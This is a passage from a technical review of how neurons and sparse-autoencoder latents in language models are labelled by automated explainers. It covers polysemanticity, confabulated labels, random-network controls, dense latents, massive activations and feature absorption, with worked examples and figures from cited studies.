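| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5 9B, token-level | Latents with a shared meaning that no surface rule can replace | 17.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5 9B, passage averages | The same | 34.8% |

Dooms and Wilhelm ran single tokens through GPT-2 Small without any context and recorded which SAE latents activated. In one later layer, 76% of latents activated on at least one lone token. These latents may also respond to context, so they aren't necessarily pure word detectors. Dooms and Wilhelm attribute the result to the training data. Some short sequences occur over a million times more often than others, so an SAE reduces its overall error most by learning those first. When they gave the SAE a separate table for rebuilding each token, fewer than 5% of its latents activated on any lone token.

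This explanation is an alternative to the theorem, since it depends on how often tokens occur rather than how widely reasoning varies. Der and colleagues suggest a third, that the network's state at each token has to record the current position and predict the next word, which leaves a lot of low-level detail for an SAE to reconstruct. The three explanations could all be true.

For the more recent survey, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 latents at random from each SAE and showed a language model ten strongly activating passages for each. A latent passed if at least six passages shared a meaning or function and no surface rule could explain the pattern. The 82.8% of token-level latents that failed include some with no clear pattern, so not all of them detect surface patterns. The rules also counted names of people and places as surface patterns, so a latent for a famous bridge could fail. Because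 the judge was a language model reading strongly activating passages, it could confuse words with meanings in the same ways as an explainer.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted only the clearest word detectors. A latent qualified if one whole word and its variants filled at least 60% of its 20 strongest activations, and its strongest activation was well above the next. They found 364 such latents in GPT-2 Small, about 91% of them in the first layer. That is 0.12% of the 294,912 latents across all 12 layers. The paper reports 1.48% because it divides the 364 by the number of latents in a single layer.

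These latents are useful for checking labels because the right answer is known. On Neuronpedia, 64% of their labels contained the word that the latent detects, compared with 8% for the remaining latents. Under a stricter definition, which left 148 latents, the 64% rose to 81%. So even for word detectors, where the marked tokens make the answer nearly obvious, a substantial minority of labels describe something other than the word. Some of those labels may still be correct, since "the number seven" would be a fair label for a latent that activates on "7" but would count as a mismatch.

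## One label for a feature with several meanings

When a feature detects a single word, the correct label is obvious, even if the explainer sometimes misses it. But a polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated kinds of input, and the explainer is still usually prompted to describe it in one short phrase.

A feature is polysemantic only if every accurate description of it is a list. Two other kinds of feature can look polysemantic but aren't. A feature for months activates on "June" and "October", but "months of the year" fits all of its inputs and very little else, so it has one general meaning with many instances. A feature that detects the word "bank" activates in articles about rivers and articles about loans. Those senses are unrelated, but "the word 'bank'" describes the feature exactly.

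Finding a single accurate label for a feature depends on someone noticing what its inputs have in common. A well-known polysemantic neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who studied that network at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review). If he is right, one short label would have described the neuron accurately, but nobody thought of it for years.

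### What an explainer does with a mixture

In a corpus of a million snippets, a neuron might activate on all 600 snippets about volcanoes, all 300 about weddings, all 100 about printer faults, and nothing else. An explainer that has to produce one phrase can name the most common meaning, list all three, or use a broader description that covers them.

| Label | Snippets that fit | Precision | Recall | Detection accuracy |
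|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 600 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Volcanoes, weddings and printer faults | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Significant events and disruptions | 50,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 |

The last column assumes a perfect scorer and a test with equal numbers of activating snippets and random non-activating ones. The abstraction is nearly worthless, since 49 of every 50 snippets that fit it don't activate the neuron, but it easily outscores "volcanoes", so a researcher choosing between the two by score would keep the wrong label.

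When a feature has several meanings, the correct label is a list of them, but prompts like Delphi's discourage lists. A list can also be incomplete if the labeler sees too few examples. If one in ten activating snippets concerns a printer fault, a random sample of five would include no printer faults 59% of the time, while a sample of forty would miss them only 1.5% of the time. Neuronpedia's two labels for one GPT-2 neuron look like an abstraction (names or locations) and a list (an NBA player and repeated numerals).

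### PRISM's five labels

One way out is to separate the snippets before the explainer reads them. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this in four steps:

1. **Percentile sampling.** They run 512-token excerpts of web text through the network and average the feature's activation over each excerpt. From the top 1% of excerpts they take 1,000 at evenly spaced ranks, which gives more variety than taking the very strongest.
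2. **Embedding and clustering.** A separate model turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its content. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the vectors into five clusters.
3. **Labelling.** For each cluster, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation, with brackets around the most active tokens, and writes one label.
4. **Polysemanticity scoring.** The embedding model turns the five labels into vectors, and the score is the average similarity of the ten possible pairs.

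The similarity of two label vectors *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(sᵢ, sⱼ) = (sᵢ · sⱼ) ÷ (|sᵢ| |sⱼ|)

Confusingly, a *high* average means that the labels are alike, which suggests a single meaning.

To test a label, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it. The AUC is the chance that the feature's average activation is higher on one of those texts than on a control text. Kopf and colleagues tested about 60 features in each of four models, and compared PRISM with older methods that write one label per feature. The older labels for GPT-2 XL are OpenAI's, and those for the other models come from a method that also uses the feature's effect on the output.

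| AUC | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small latents | Gemma 2 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five labels | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five labels | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Older method, one label | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The top row overstates PRISM's advantage, because PRISM gets five attempts and the older method gets one. As a control, Kopf and colleagues gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five labels belonging to other neurons. The best of the five still reached 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single label, and five labels written from random sentences reached 0.68. PRISM's 0.85 should therefore be compared with 0.65. Its best label clearly does carry information about the neuron, but its typical label is no better than OpenAI's.

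Kopf and colleagues also conclude that neurons are easier to interpret than SAE latents. I would be slow to accept this from the table, partly for a technical reason.

The paper's formula counts a pair of texts as a failure when the feature is equally active on both. A feature that is inactive on both texts would therefore pull the AUC below 0.5, which may be why the Gemma features averaged 0.43.

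### A neuron that OpenAI thought had one meaning

OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic" (possibly having a single meaning), but PRISM's labels for it include "Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods", "Personal experiences or opinions" and "Indefinite articles before contextual nouns".

These three labels seem unrelated, but they could all come from a neuron that responds to the word "a" in certain contexts. The word comes before quantities ("a dozen", "a year") and often appears in personal stories ("I had a terrible flight").

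PRISM is prone to this kind of split because the embedding represents what a whole excerpt is about, whereas the neuron may respond to a few tokens in it. If a neuron detects the word "however", its top excerpts might cover football, law, medicine, cooking and films. K-means would group them by subject, and the explainer would then look for a pattern within each group.

Kopf and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with a person's for six features. A co-author labelled each feature's clusters without seeing Gemini's labels, and rated how varied each feature was. The ratings correlated highly with PRISM's scores, though six features are too few to establish much. The labels agreed less well. For one neuron, the co-author and Gemini both gave labels for special occasions and US presidents, but the co-author also wrote "separation" and "encryption" where Gemini wrote "recollection" and "personal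 experiences".

### Does asking for five clusters guarantee five meanings?

K-means returns five clusters however many meanings the feature has. Kopf and colleagues reply that the polysemanticity score corrects for this, because a feature with one meaning will have similar clusters with similar labels, and the score will reflect this. This happens in one of their examples, where nearly every cluster got a label about units of time. They leave the effect of changing the number of clusters to future work.

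The reply works only if the explainer gives similar labels to similar clusters. Kopf and colleagues observe that Gemini tends to add the context in which the active tokens appear, and the clusters are separated by context. Two clusters of the "however" neuron could get the labels "contrasts in match reports" and "exceptions in legal rulings", which would make the neuron look more polysemantic than it is.

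The score also doesn't distinguish several true meanings from several false labels. Kopf and colleagues calculated it for random sets of labels, which were usually much less alike than a feature's own five. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where a neuron's own labels were often about as dissimilar as random ones. Many of these labels may be wrong, since their average AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. Kopf and colleagues instead interpret the dissimilarity as a sign that the labels are more diverse.

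*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does not fix the number of meanings in advance. GPT-4o, instructed to favour completeness, writes long descriptions of the snippets that activate a neuron most strongly, then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol '#'". A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN groups conditions with similar wording and determines the number of groups. GPT-4o then rewrites one label from each group up to five times, guided by simulation scores.

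Neurons had an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Liu and colleagues chose the 200 neurons in each layer that activated most often, so these neurons are not typical. NeuronScope's simulation score was about 0.05 to 0.10 higher with rewriting than without it. Both versions use several labels, so this comparison doesn't show that several labels are better than one.

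NeuronScope's count also reflects how GPT-4o writes, since the algorithm clusters GPT-4o's sentences without using the activations. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, it produced six labels, all about code. One is about the "#" that starts a Python comment, another is about the first character of a comment line, and two more are about faulty code and unfinished code. GPT-4o's original descriptions also mentioned words like "calculate" and "compute". Only these words might be a separate meaning, but none of the six labels mentions them.

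For another neuron in the same layer, several labels are worse than one. An older method had found that it activates on Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono. These are all American university towns, and that phrase would make a good label. NeuronScope instead gives three labels: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and any town in the world. These describe one subject at three levels of generality, and the last is far too broad.

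### Splitting the neuron itself

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) cluster a neuron's strong activations without using the explainer. They assume that if a neuron responds to two different concepts, different neurons in the layer below drive it for each one. For each strong activation, they multiply every incoming signal by its weight to get the exact contribution of each lower neuron. They then use HDBSCAN to group the activations by these contributions.

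The method then replaces the neuron with one subunit per group. If a lower neuron contributes mainly to one group, that group's subunit gets its whole weight. If it has no clear owner, the subunits share the weight equally. A small invented case shows the arithmetic:

| | Input from "fur" | Input from "strings" | Input from "indoors" | Dog picture (4, 0, 1) | Violin picture (0, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
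| Original weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Subunit 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Subunit 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The subunits always add up to the original neuron, so the network behaves exactly as before. "Dogs" is now a good label for one subunit and "violins" for the other, although neither was a good label for the whole neuron.

Bağcı and colleagues tested this on DINOv2, an image model. They labelled each unit with a single concept and measured how well the label predicted the unit's activation across a whole image collection. The average score rose from 10.5 for the original neurons to 34.1 for the subunits. The similarity score for each unit's top images also rose, from 36.2 to 64.9. The best SAE scored nearly as high on the labelling test, at 33.0, but putting its reconstruction into the model lowered classification accuracy from 84.3% to 81.3%.

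This is better evidence for polysemantic neurons than a count of labels, because a wordy explainer can't create the groups. It isn't conclusive, though, because a network might recognise dogs sometimes by their fur and sometimes by their ears, and DUNE could then split in two a neuron that detects only dogs.

### The case that most neurons have one main job

Cammarata started the OpenAI project that labelled GPT-2 XL, and for years he accepted that neurons were mostly a tangle. He reversed that view in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he reports preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B, an open language model, in which roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

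He attributes most of the remaining variety to neurons that, during training, start responding to things related to what they already detect. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would list unrelated triggers, but each step makes sense. Similarly, a neuron for the *Titanic* activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines.

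Cammarata also blames the tools. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's "unrelated" activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only earlier text. PRISM and NeuronScope have the same limitation, because their prompts rule out descriptions that depend on words after the active token. A neuron's activation can't depend on later words, but the neuron can help predict the next word, and that word may be the only thing its snippets share.

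A companion paper gives this view more support. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, group a neuron's activations by which parts of the network drive it and which parts use its output, rather than by the subject of the text. In Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, most neurons had either one group or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. The paper does accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. It gives the example of a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes. (The two words share an ending, which may or may not be the reason.)

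The labels in that study predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage, but they were tested only against random text. More impressively, texts written from the labels activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Researchers at Anthropic approached the question from the output side. When a neuron activates, it adds a fixed vector *w*, multiplied by its activation *a*, to the network's internal state:

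h → h + a·w

Only *a* changes between inputs, however varied they are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" both times, but an automatic label based on the text that activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

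### Positive and negative activations

The John neuron also shows why the two poles need separate labels. In Llama and Qwen models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, a gate *g* and a second signal *u*:

a = SiLU(g) × u,  where SiLU(g) = g ÷ (1 + e^(−g))

When *g* is large and positive, the gate is open and SiLU(g) is close to *g*. When *g* is negative, the gate is nearly closed, but SiLU(g) is slightly below zero. The signal *u* can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron pushes the network in opposite directions in these two cases.

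If one pole of a neuron responds to French and the other to contract law, a label based on the largest activations of either sign would have to cover both. The neuron would look polysemantic, although the network can distinguish the two by their sign. If 90% of poles have one meaning, a label for the whole neuron will often have to name two meanings.

Looking only at positive activations avoids the mixture but can miss the neuron's main function. With *u* = −3 and an open gate (*g* = 4), the activation is −11.8. With the same *u* and *g* = −1, the activation is +0.8, because the closed gate still outputs a small negative number. Shone and Dunlap report that the John neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so its positive activations all come from a closed gate. A pipeline that sorted by highest activation would base its label on this leakage and miss the negative activations,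 which promote "John".

PRISM considers only positive activations, so mixed poles can't explain the variety it finds, but leakage might explain some of it. Leakage could be one reason PRISM's labels did worse on Llama than on GPT-2 XL, whose neurons have no gate and almost never have activations far below zero. SAE latents avoid the problem because their activations are never negative.

### Where the two views conflict

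Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the papers describe different things. PRISM and NeuronScope describe which text activates a neuron, while Shone and Dunlap describe what the neuron adds to the model's output. The John neuron responds to varied text but promotes a single word, so both descriptions can be correct. The label "promotes the word 'John'" is useful to someone who wants to change the model's answer, but poor for someone searching for text about password cracking.

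Cammarata's claim is harder to reconcile with PRISM, because it covers what neurons detect as well as what they do. Kopf and colleagues conclude that individual features encode "a highly diverse and heterogeneous set of concepts", whereas Cammarata thinks the concepts in most such sets are related and stem from one function. Weak activations can't explain the difference. PRISM samples the top 1% of excerpts, and Tigges and colleagues place most of a neuron's influence above the 97th percentile of its activations, so both concern roughly the same range of strong activations.

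The difference comes partly from the choice of model, since Cammarata's figure is for a much newer network than GPT-2 XL. It also depends on what counts as "one job". An if-and-only-if label for the "diy" neuron would have to list its triggers, but Cammarata would still count the neuron as having one job. He warns that the percentage depends on such choices and on how far into the weak activations one looks.

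So far the 90% figure rests on his team's own audits. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes a planned labelling study to test the figure. Its first results instead cover how many neurons a model needs for each token, which rises from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. A model could need that many neurons even if each had only one meaning.

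PRISM's benchmark gives some support to Cammarata. If a neuron had five meanings and PRISM had named them all, texts written from any of the five labels would activate it, and the average label would score nearly as well as the best. In GPT-2 XL, the best label scored 0.85 and the average 0.65, while labels taken from other neurons averaged 0.52. If every good label scored 0.85 and every bad one 0.52, about two in five would be good. This rough estimate is probably low, because the best of five scores is partly due to luck. Even so, most of PRISM's extra labels don't seem to name extra meanings, and two good labels can still describe the same meaning.

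## Coherent labels for features without a clear theme

When a feature has several meanings, a label can at least name one of them. Some features have no theme that a short phrase could state, but an explainer will usually write a readable label for them anyway. Such a label is a confabulation, meaning that it states a theme the feature's activations do not share. (Psychologists use the word for false accounts that people give without intending to deceive.)

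In the clearest cases, the label fits activating text no more often than it fits any other text:

P(text fits label | feature active) ≈ P(text fits label)

If 5% of all snippets mention animals, and 5% of a latent's activating snippets do, the label "animals" carries no information about the latent. An explainer could still write that label if three of the first five activating snippets happened to mention an animal.

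### Why explainers find themes anyway

A prompt to describe what the snippets have in common implies that they share something. PRISM's prompt, for example, instructs the explainer to summarise the snippets' shared concept. Prompts seldom allow "no pattern" as an answer, although DECODE, the label-checking tool, has a "noisy activation" category. Even the annotators in the BERT study, who could report no pattern, agreed on a pattern in 14% of the random sets.

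Chance supplies plenty of themes. Suppose there are 1,000 possible themes, each of which fits 5% of ordinary snippets independently of the others. The probability that at least three of five random snippets fit some theme is

1 − (1 − 0.00116)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.69

Such narrow themes almost never fit 12 of 20 snippets by chance, but broader themes are easy to find. A theme that fits half of all snippets will fit at least 14 of 20 about 6% of the time, so with 100 such themes to choose from, the explainer will almost certainly find one that does. Delphi's instruction to ignore uninformative examples lets the explainer disregard the other six. Larger samples should therefore make confabulated labels vaguer, but not necessarily rarer.

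### Snippets with nothing in common

The decisive test is to give the explainer snippets that have no common cause. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* includes a test of this kind for GPT-2 XL. Instead of excerpts that strongly activated a neuron, the researchers drew random sentences from a web corpus. They kept the sizes of the five clusters, but shuffled the sentences and the marked tokens among them. Gemini then labelled each cluster as usual, and the researchers tested whether texts written from the labels activated the neuron. The scores are AUCs, with 95% intervals in brackets:

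| Source of the five labels | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own clusters | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) |
| Random sentences | 0.68 (0.59–0.76) | 0.54 (0.50–0.58) |

The average for random sentences is close to 0.5, the score for guessing, so the typical label told the researchers almost nothing about the neuron. The best-of-five figure looks better mainly because it's the highest of five attempts. If a label has nothing to do with a neuron, an AUC from ten texts and a large control set varies around its mean with a standard deviation of about

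1 ÷ √(12 × 10) ≈ 0.09

The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Taking the highest of five would alone raise an AUC of 0.54 to about 0.65. Texts written from the same label also resemble one another, which makes each AUC more variable and could account for the rest of the increase.

Kopf and colleagues expected that Gemini could not write a coherent description of unrelated sentences. Their scores show that the descriptions did not fit the neurons, but a coherent description can also fail to fit.

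Another experiment provides labels for latents without a clear theme. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the input vector for every token in trained Pythia models with fresh random noise. A word never has the same vector twice, so nothing about the words can activate a latent. They trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score labels for the latents.

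The paper shows 16 control latents with their scores, and all of them received a label. Most of the labels are lists of grammatical categories, such as "prepositions and articles, occasionally conjunctions", which is the kind of vague theme that would appear by chance. Only one label includes the caveat that no part of speech stands out. Another label begins with "function words and common words", although the latent's three strongest activations were on "taxes" and the word fragments "wi" and "rac".

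The fuzzing scores of the 16 ranged from 0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.49, so the scorer did no better than guessing. (Even these latents may not be completely themeless. For both of those from the last layer tested, every snippet shown opens at the start of a document, so they may respond to position.)

A made-up theme gets a low score only if the score depends on the label. Chen's mark-counting rule shows that a scorer can do well without using the label at all. Even a version that wasn't given the number of marks in the non-activating snippets reached 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the stored language-model scorers. Language-model scorers don't necessarily use this shortcut, though. When Chen equalised the marks, the original rule fell to 0.499, while the accuracy of a Llama scorer changed by only 0.001. The control latents of Heap and colleagues also suggest that scorers don't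 just count marks, since a scorer that did would probably have done well on them too. Chen recommends checking that a scorer does worse when it is given a shuffled label. In one such check, a scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In their main experiment, Heap and colleagues kept the text the same but replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix. In one version they also randomised the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, and in another they kept the trained embeddings. They trained SAEs on each version and scored 100 latents per SAE.

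In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. The paper prints 16 randomly sampled latents for each version, two from each of eight layers. Their averages show the same thing:

| Network | Fuzzing score | Spread over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.09 |
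| Trained, with noise as input | 0.49 | 0.54 |

(The last column measures how widely a latent's activation is distributed over different tokens, with 0 meaning that it all falls on one token.)

The scores distinguish trained networks from random ones better in small models. Heap and colleagues found lower scores for randomised versions of the 70-million-parameter model, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

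Many of the explainer's labels for these thousands of latents are true. A latent in one random network activates on "vegetables", and its label names that word. Another activates on the ampersand. Its label describes that character and scored a perfect 1.

This is possible because text has structure that even a random network passes on. A word that always enters the network as the same vector will tend to produce similar activations wherever it appears, whatever the weights. Heap and colleagues give a simple version of the argument. Suppose that an input *x* combines a few active concepts from a long list *z*, so that *x* = *Dz* plus a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives

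Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

Multiplying by *W* changes the directions from *D* to *WD*, but the same few entries of *z* are active, so an SAE trained on *Wx* can still find them, even if *W* is random. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which seemed to make the data even sparser in small simulations. The researchers do not determine how much each effect contributes.

A label like "the word 'vegetables'" can describe the input correctly without revealing anything the network has learned. The label isn't a confabulation, but a researcher would be wrong to take it as evidence of learned computation.

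The trained and random networks differ in how widely their latents spread over tokens, which the scores don't show. In the later half of the layers, the printed latents of the trained network have an average spread of 0.52, compared with 0.07 for both random networks. At every depth, the random networks' latents are mostly word detectors. Only the trained network also has latents that activate on many different tokens and still get high-scoring labels.

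Some labels for the random networks look confabulated. One latent's snippets include "DRIFT", "GIFT", "FIFTY", "LIFT" and "NIFTY", which share the letters "IFT". Its label describes quantities, measurements and percentages, which fits only "FIFTY", yet the label scored 0.77. Another latent's snippets contain "Parcourez", "Découvrir" and "couple", but its label, "Polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.95. Unless that latent also activates on thanks in text that the paper doesn't show, both the label and its score are misleading.

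### Random latents in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.
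- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights, which largely determine what activates each latent, stay random. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 latents from each SAE, using up to 15 of the snippets that activated each latent most strongly. It then used each label to try to tell 50 activating snippets from 50 random non-activating ones. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and about 0.88 for the soft-frozen version of the same design. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high label score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

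The conclusion is sound, but the comparison of 0.90 with 0.88 is weak support for it. A label describes what activates a latent, and that depends on the encoder, which was free to learn in the soft-frozen SAE. The decoder had considerable freedom too. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

in any perpendicular direction. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent could therefore reach a cosine of nearly 0.6 with a real feature, which is far from random.

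The frozen encoder is the better test of labels because its random weights determine which contexts activate a latent. Its labels did much worse, but about 30% of the latents still scored above 0.7. As with the random directions in BERT, a label can accurately describe the snippets even if the network doesn't use the direction.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check what an SAE had found. In their more realistic setting, all four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

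### Latents that are active on much of the text

Besides meaningless latents with good labels, there are latents that have a real function but whose snippets look like noise. The main examples are dense latents, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines as latents that activate on more than a tenth of all tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had found that some training settings produced many dense latents and that the resulting SAEs seemed noticeably less interpretable.

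Suppose a latent activates on 30% of tokens, scattered at random. Only about one in 90,000 32-token snippets would contain no active token (0.7³²). Almost any piece of text is then an activating snippet, so a sample from across the latent's range looks like a sample of the whole corpus. Even at 10%, about 97% of snippets would contain an active token. Real dense latents often activate in long runs, which leaves more snippets without an active token, but the activating snippets still give the explainer very little information about what activates the latent. Detection scoring also becomes awkward, because it needs snippets where the latent doesn't activate.

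Dense latents arise from something in the network's own activations and are not just a by-product of training the SAE. Sun and colleagues tested this on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the part of the layer's activations that the dense latents represent and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the part represented by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before.

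Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can go either way. Sun and colleagues identified six roles:

| Role | What the latents track or do | Why snippets may not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or document | The start may lie outside the snippet |
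| Context binding | The current topic, whatever it is | The topic differs between documents |
| Nullspace | In some cases, how certain the network is about the next token | The effect is on the whole prediction |
| Alphabet | Promote or suppress next tokens with a given first letter | The effect is on the output |
| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | The category covers much of any text |
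| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | No description in words is known |

Whether a latent seems interpretable can depend on whether the explainer looks at the text that activates it or at its effect on the output. One alphabet latent activates on 16% of tokens, which have no obvious theme, but 98 of the 100 next tokens it affects most start with "R". A label based on the output would be short and accurate, even though nobody could describe the latent from snippets of activating text.

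Context-binding latents are the most awkward to label. Sun and colleagues had Gemini label one of them repeatedly, each time from five snippets. Snippets from the same document led to specific labels, such as "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music", while snippets from different documents led to vague ones, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

The specific labels are weak evidence by themselves, since any five snippets from an article about a band are likely to be about that band. The researchers therefore tested how the latents affect the text Gemma writes. They gave Gemma a passage, pushed its internal state towards one of two opposite latents, and let it continue the text. Gemini then judged which latent's snippets the continuation resembled. For one pair, when the push changed Gemini's judgement, the change was in the expected direction 81.5% of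 the time.

For the pairs that responded most, Gemini found 2–5% of cases unclear when it compared the continuation with snippets from the same passage, and 53–80% when the snippets came from other passages.

These latents may work like slots that hold whatever the text is currently about. If so, the label "Greta Van Fleet" correctly describes what the latent represented in that article, but not what it represents in general. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the latents instead represent some abstract property that is hard to describe.

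The six categories of known roles cover less than half of the dense latents, mostly in a single model. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of ordinary features. They also warn that dense latents may together represent something real even if no single latent matches it.

### Massive activations

The last possibility matters for some of the latents that researchers are most likely to look up. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first. These values have little to do with the meaning of the text, but they are so large that 70–99.9% of the variation in a middle layer can lie along one direction, the first principal component.

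In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan show that SAEs often rebuild this direction from many latents, and that the choice of latents is arbitrary. Let *v* be the direction and *e* any vector perpendicular to it. Two equally active latents can then produce *v* together, because the rest cancels:

(v + e) + (v − e) = 2v

Another training run can use a different *e* and rebuild the activations just as well. A common type of SAE limits only how many latents are active, so its training doesn't favour one solution over another. Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles. They found 38 to 106 tiles in each SAE, about 1% of the latents that were ever active.

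The tiles matter because they dominate when researchers rank latents by importance, meaning how much removing a latent damages the network's predictions. In the five worst-affected models, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about half that number among 50 latents chosen at random. In four models examined further, removing only the part of a top latent perpendicular to *v* caused 88–100% of the damage caused by removing the whole latent. Removing a tile can therefore hurt the network by upsetting the cancellation, even if the tile represents no concept of its own.

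This evidence is about the latents' directions rather than their labels, but it suggests where to expect confabulation. Someone who labels the most important latents first will start with the tiles. In Llama 3.1 8B, the latents that reconstruct this direction activate almost only at the first position, so their snippets may share no words or subjects. An explainer prompted for a shared theme might well supply one anyway. A second training run would also produce different latents to label.

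The problem depends on the model and the SAE. It doesn't appear in Gemma 2, where 87–92% of the top 50 latents recur between runs. In GPT-2, a small penalty on the size of activations raised the proportion that recurred from 6% to 95%. Delisle and Tan recommend removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. This raised the proportion to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Leaving latents that align with that direction out of the importance ranking gave the same result without retraining the SAE.

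## Accurate-looking labels that hide exceptions

A label can be wrong even when it describes an obvious theme that fits every activating snippet. Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, includes a latent whose snippets all show it activating on words starting with S, so anyone who reads them will label it "words starting with S". But the latent doesn't activate on "short", and nothing in the snippets indicates this exception.

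Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this pattern absorption in *A is for Absorption*. A general latent doesn't activate on some cases of its concept because a more specific latent, here one for the word "short", activates on them instead. They tested hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in all of them.

Absorption lowers a label's precision because some inputs fit the label without activating the latent. The paper calls this low recall because it treats the latent as a detector and measures the share of S-words that the latent detects. That share is the label's precision.

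### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues studied spelling, where the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that ended with a word and the phrase "has the first letter:", and recorded the network's activations at the word. They used these activations to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept directly from the activations. For each letter, they looked for the latent whose encoder most resembled the probe.

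Most letters had one or two obvious candidate latents, but no SAE had latents that classified words as well as the probes did. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510, the one for S, reached an F1 of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the probe detected the S and Gemma could spell the word. Latent 1085, which activates on "short" and "SHORT", activated instead.

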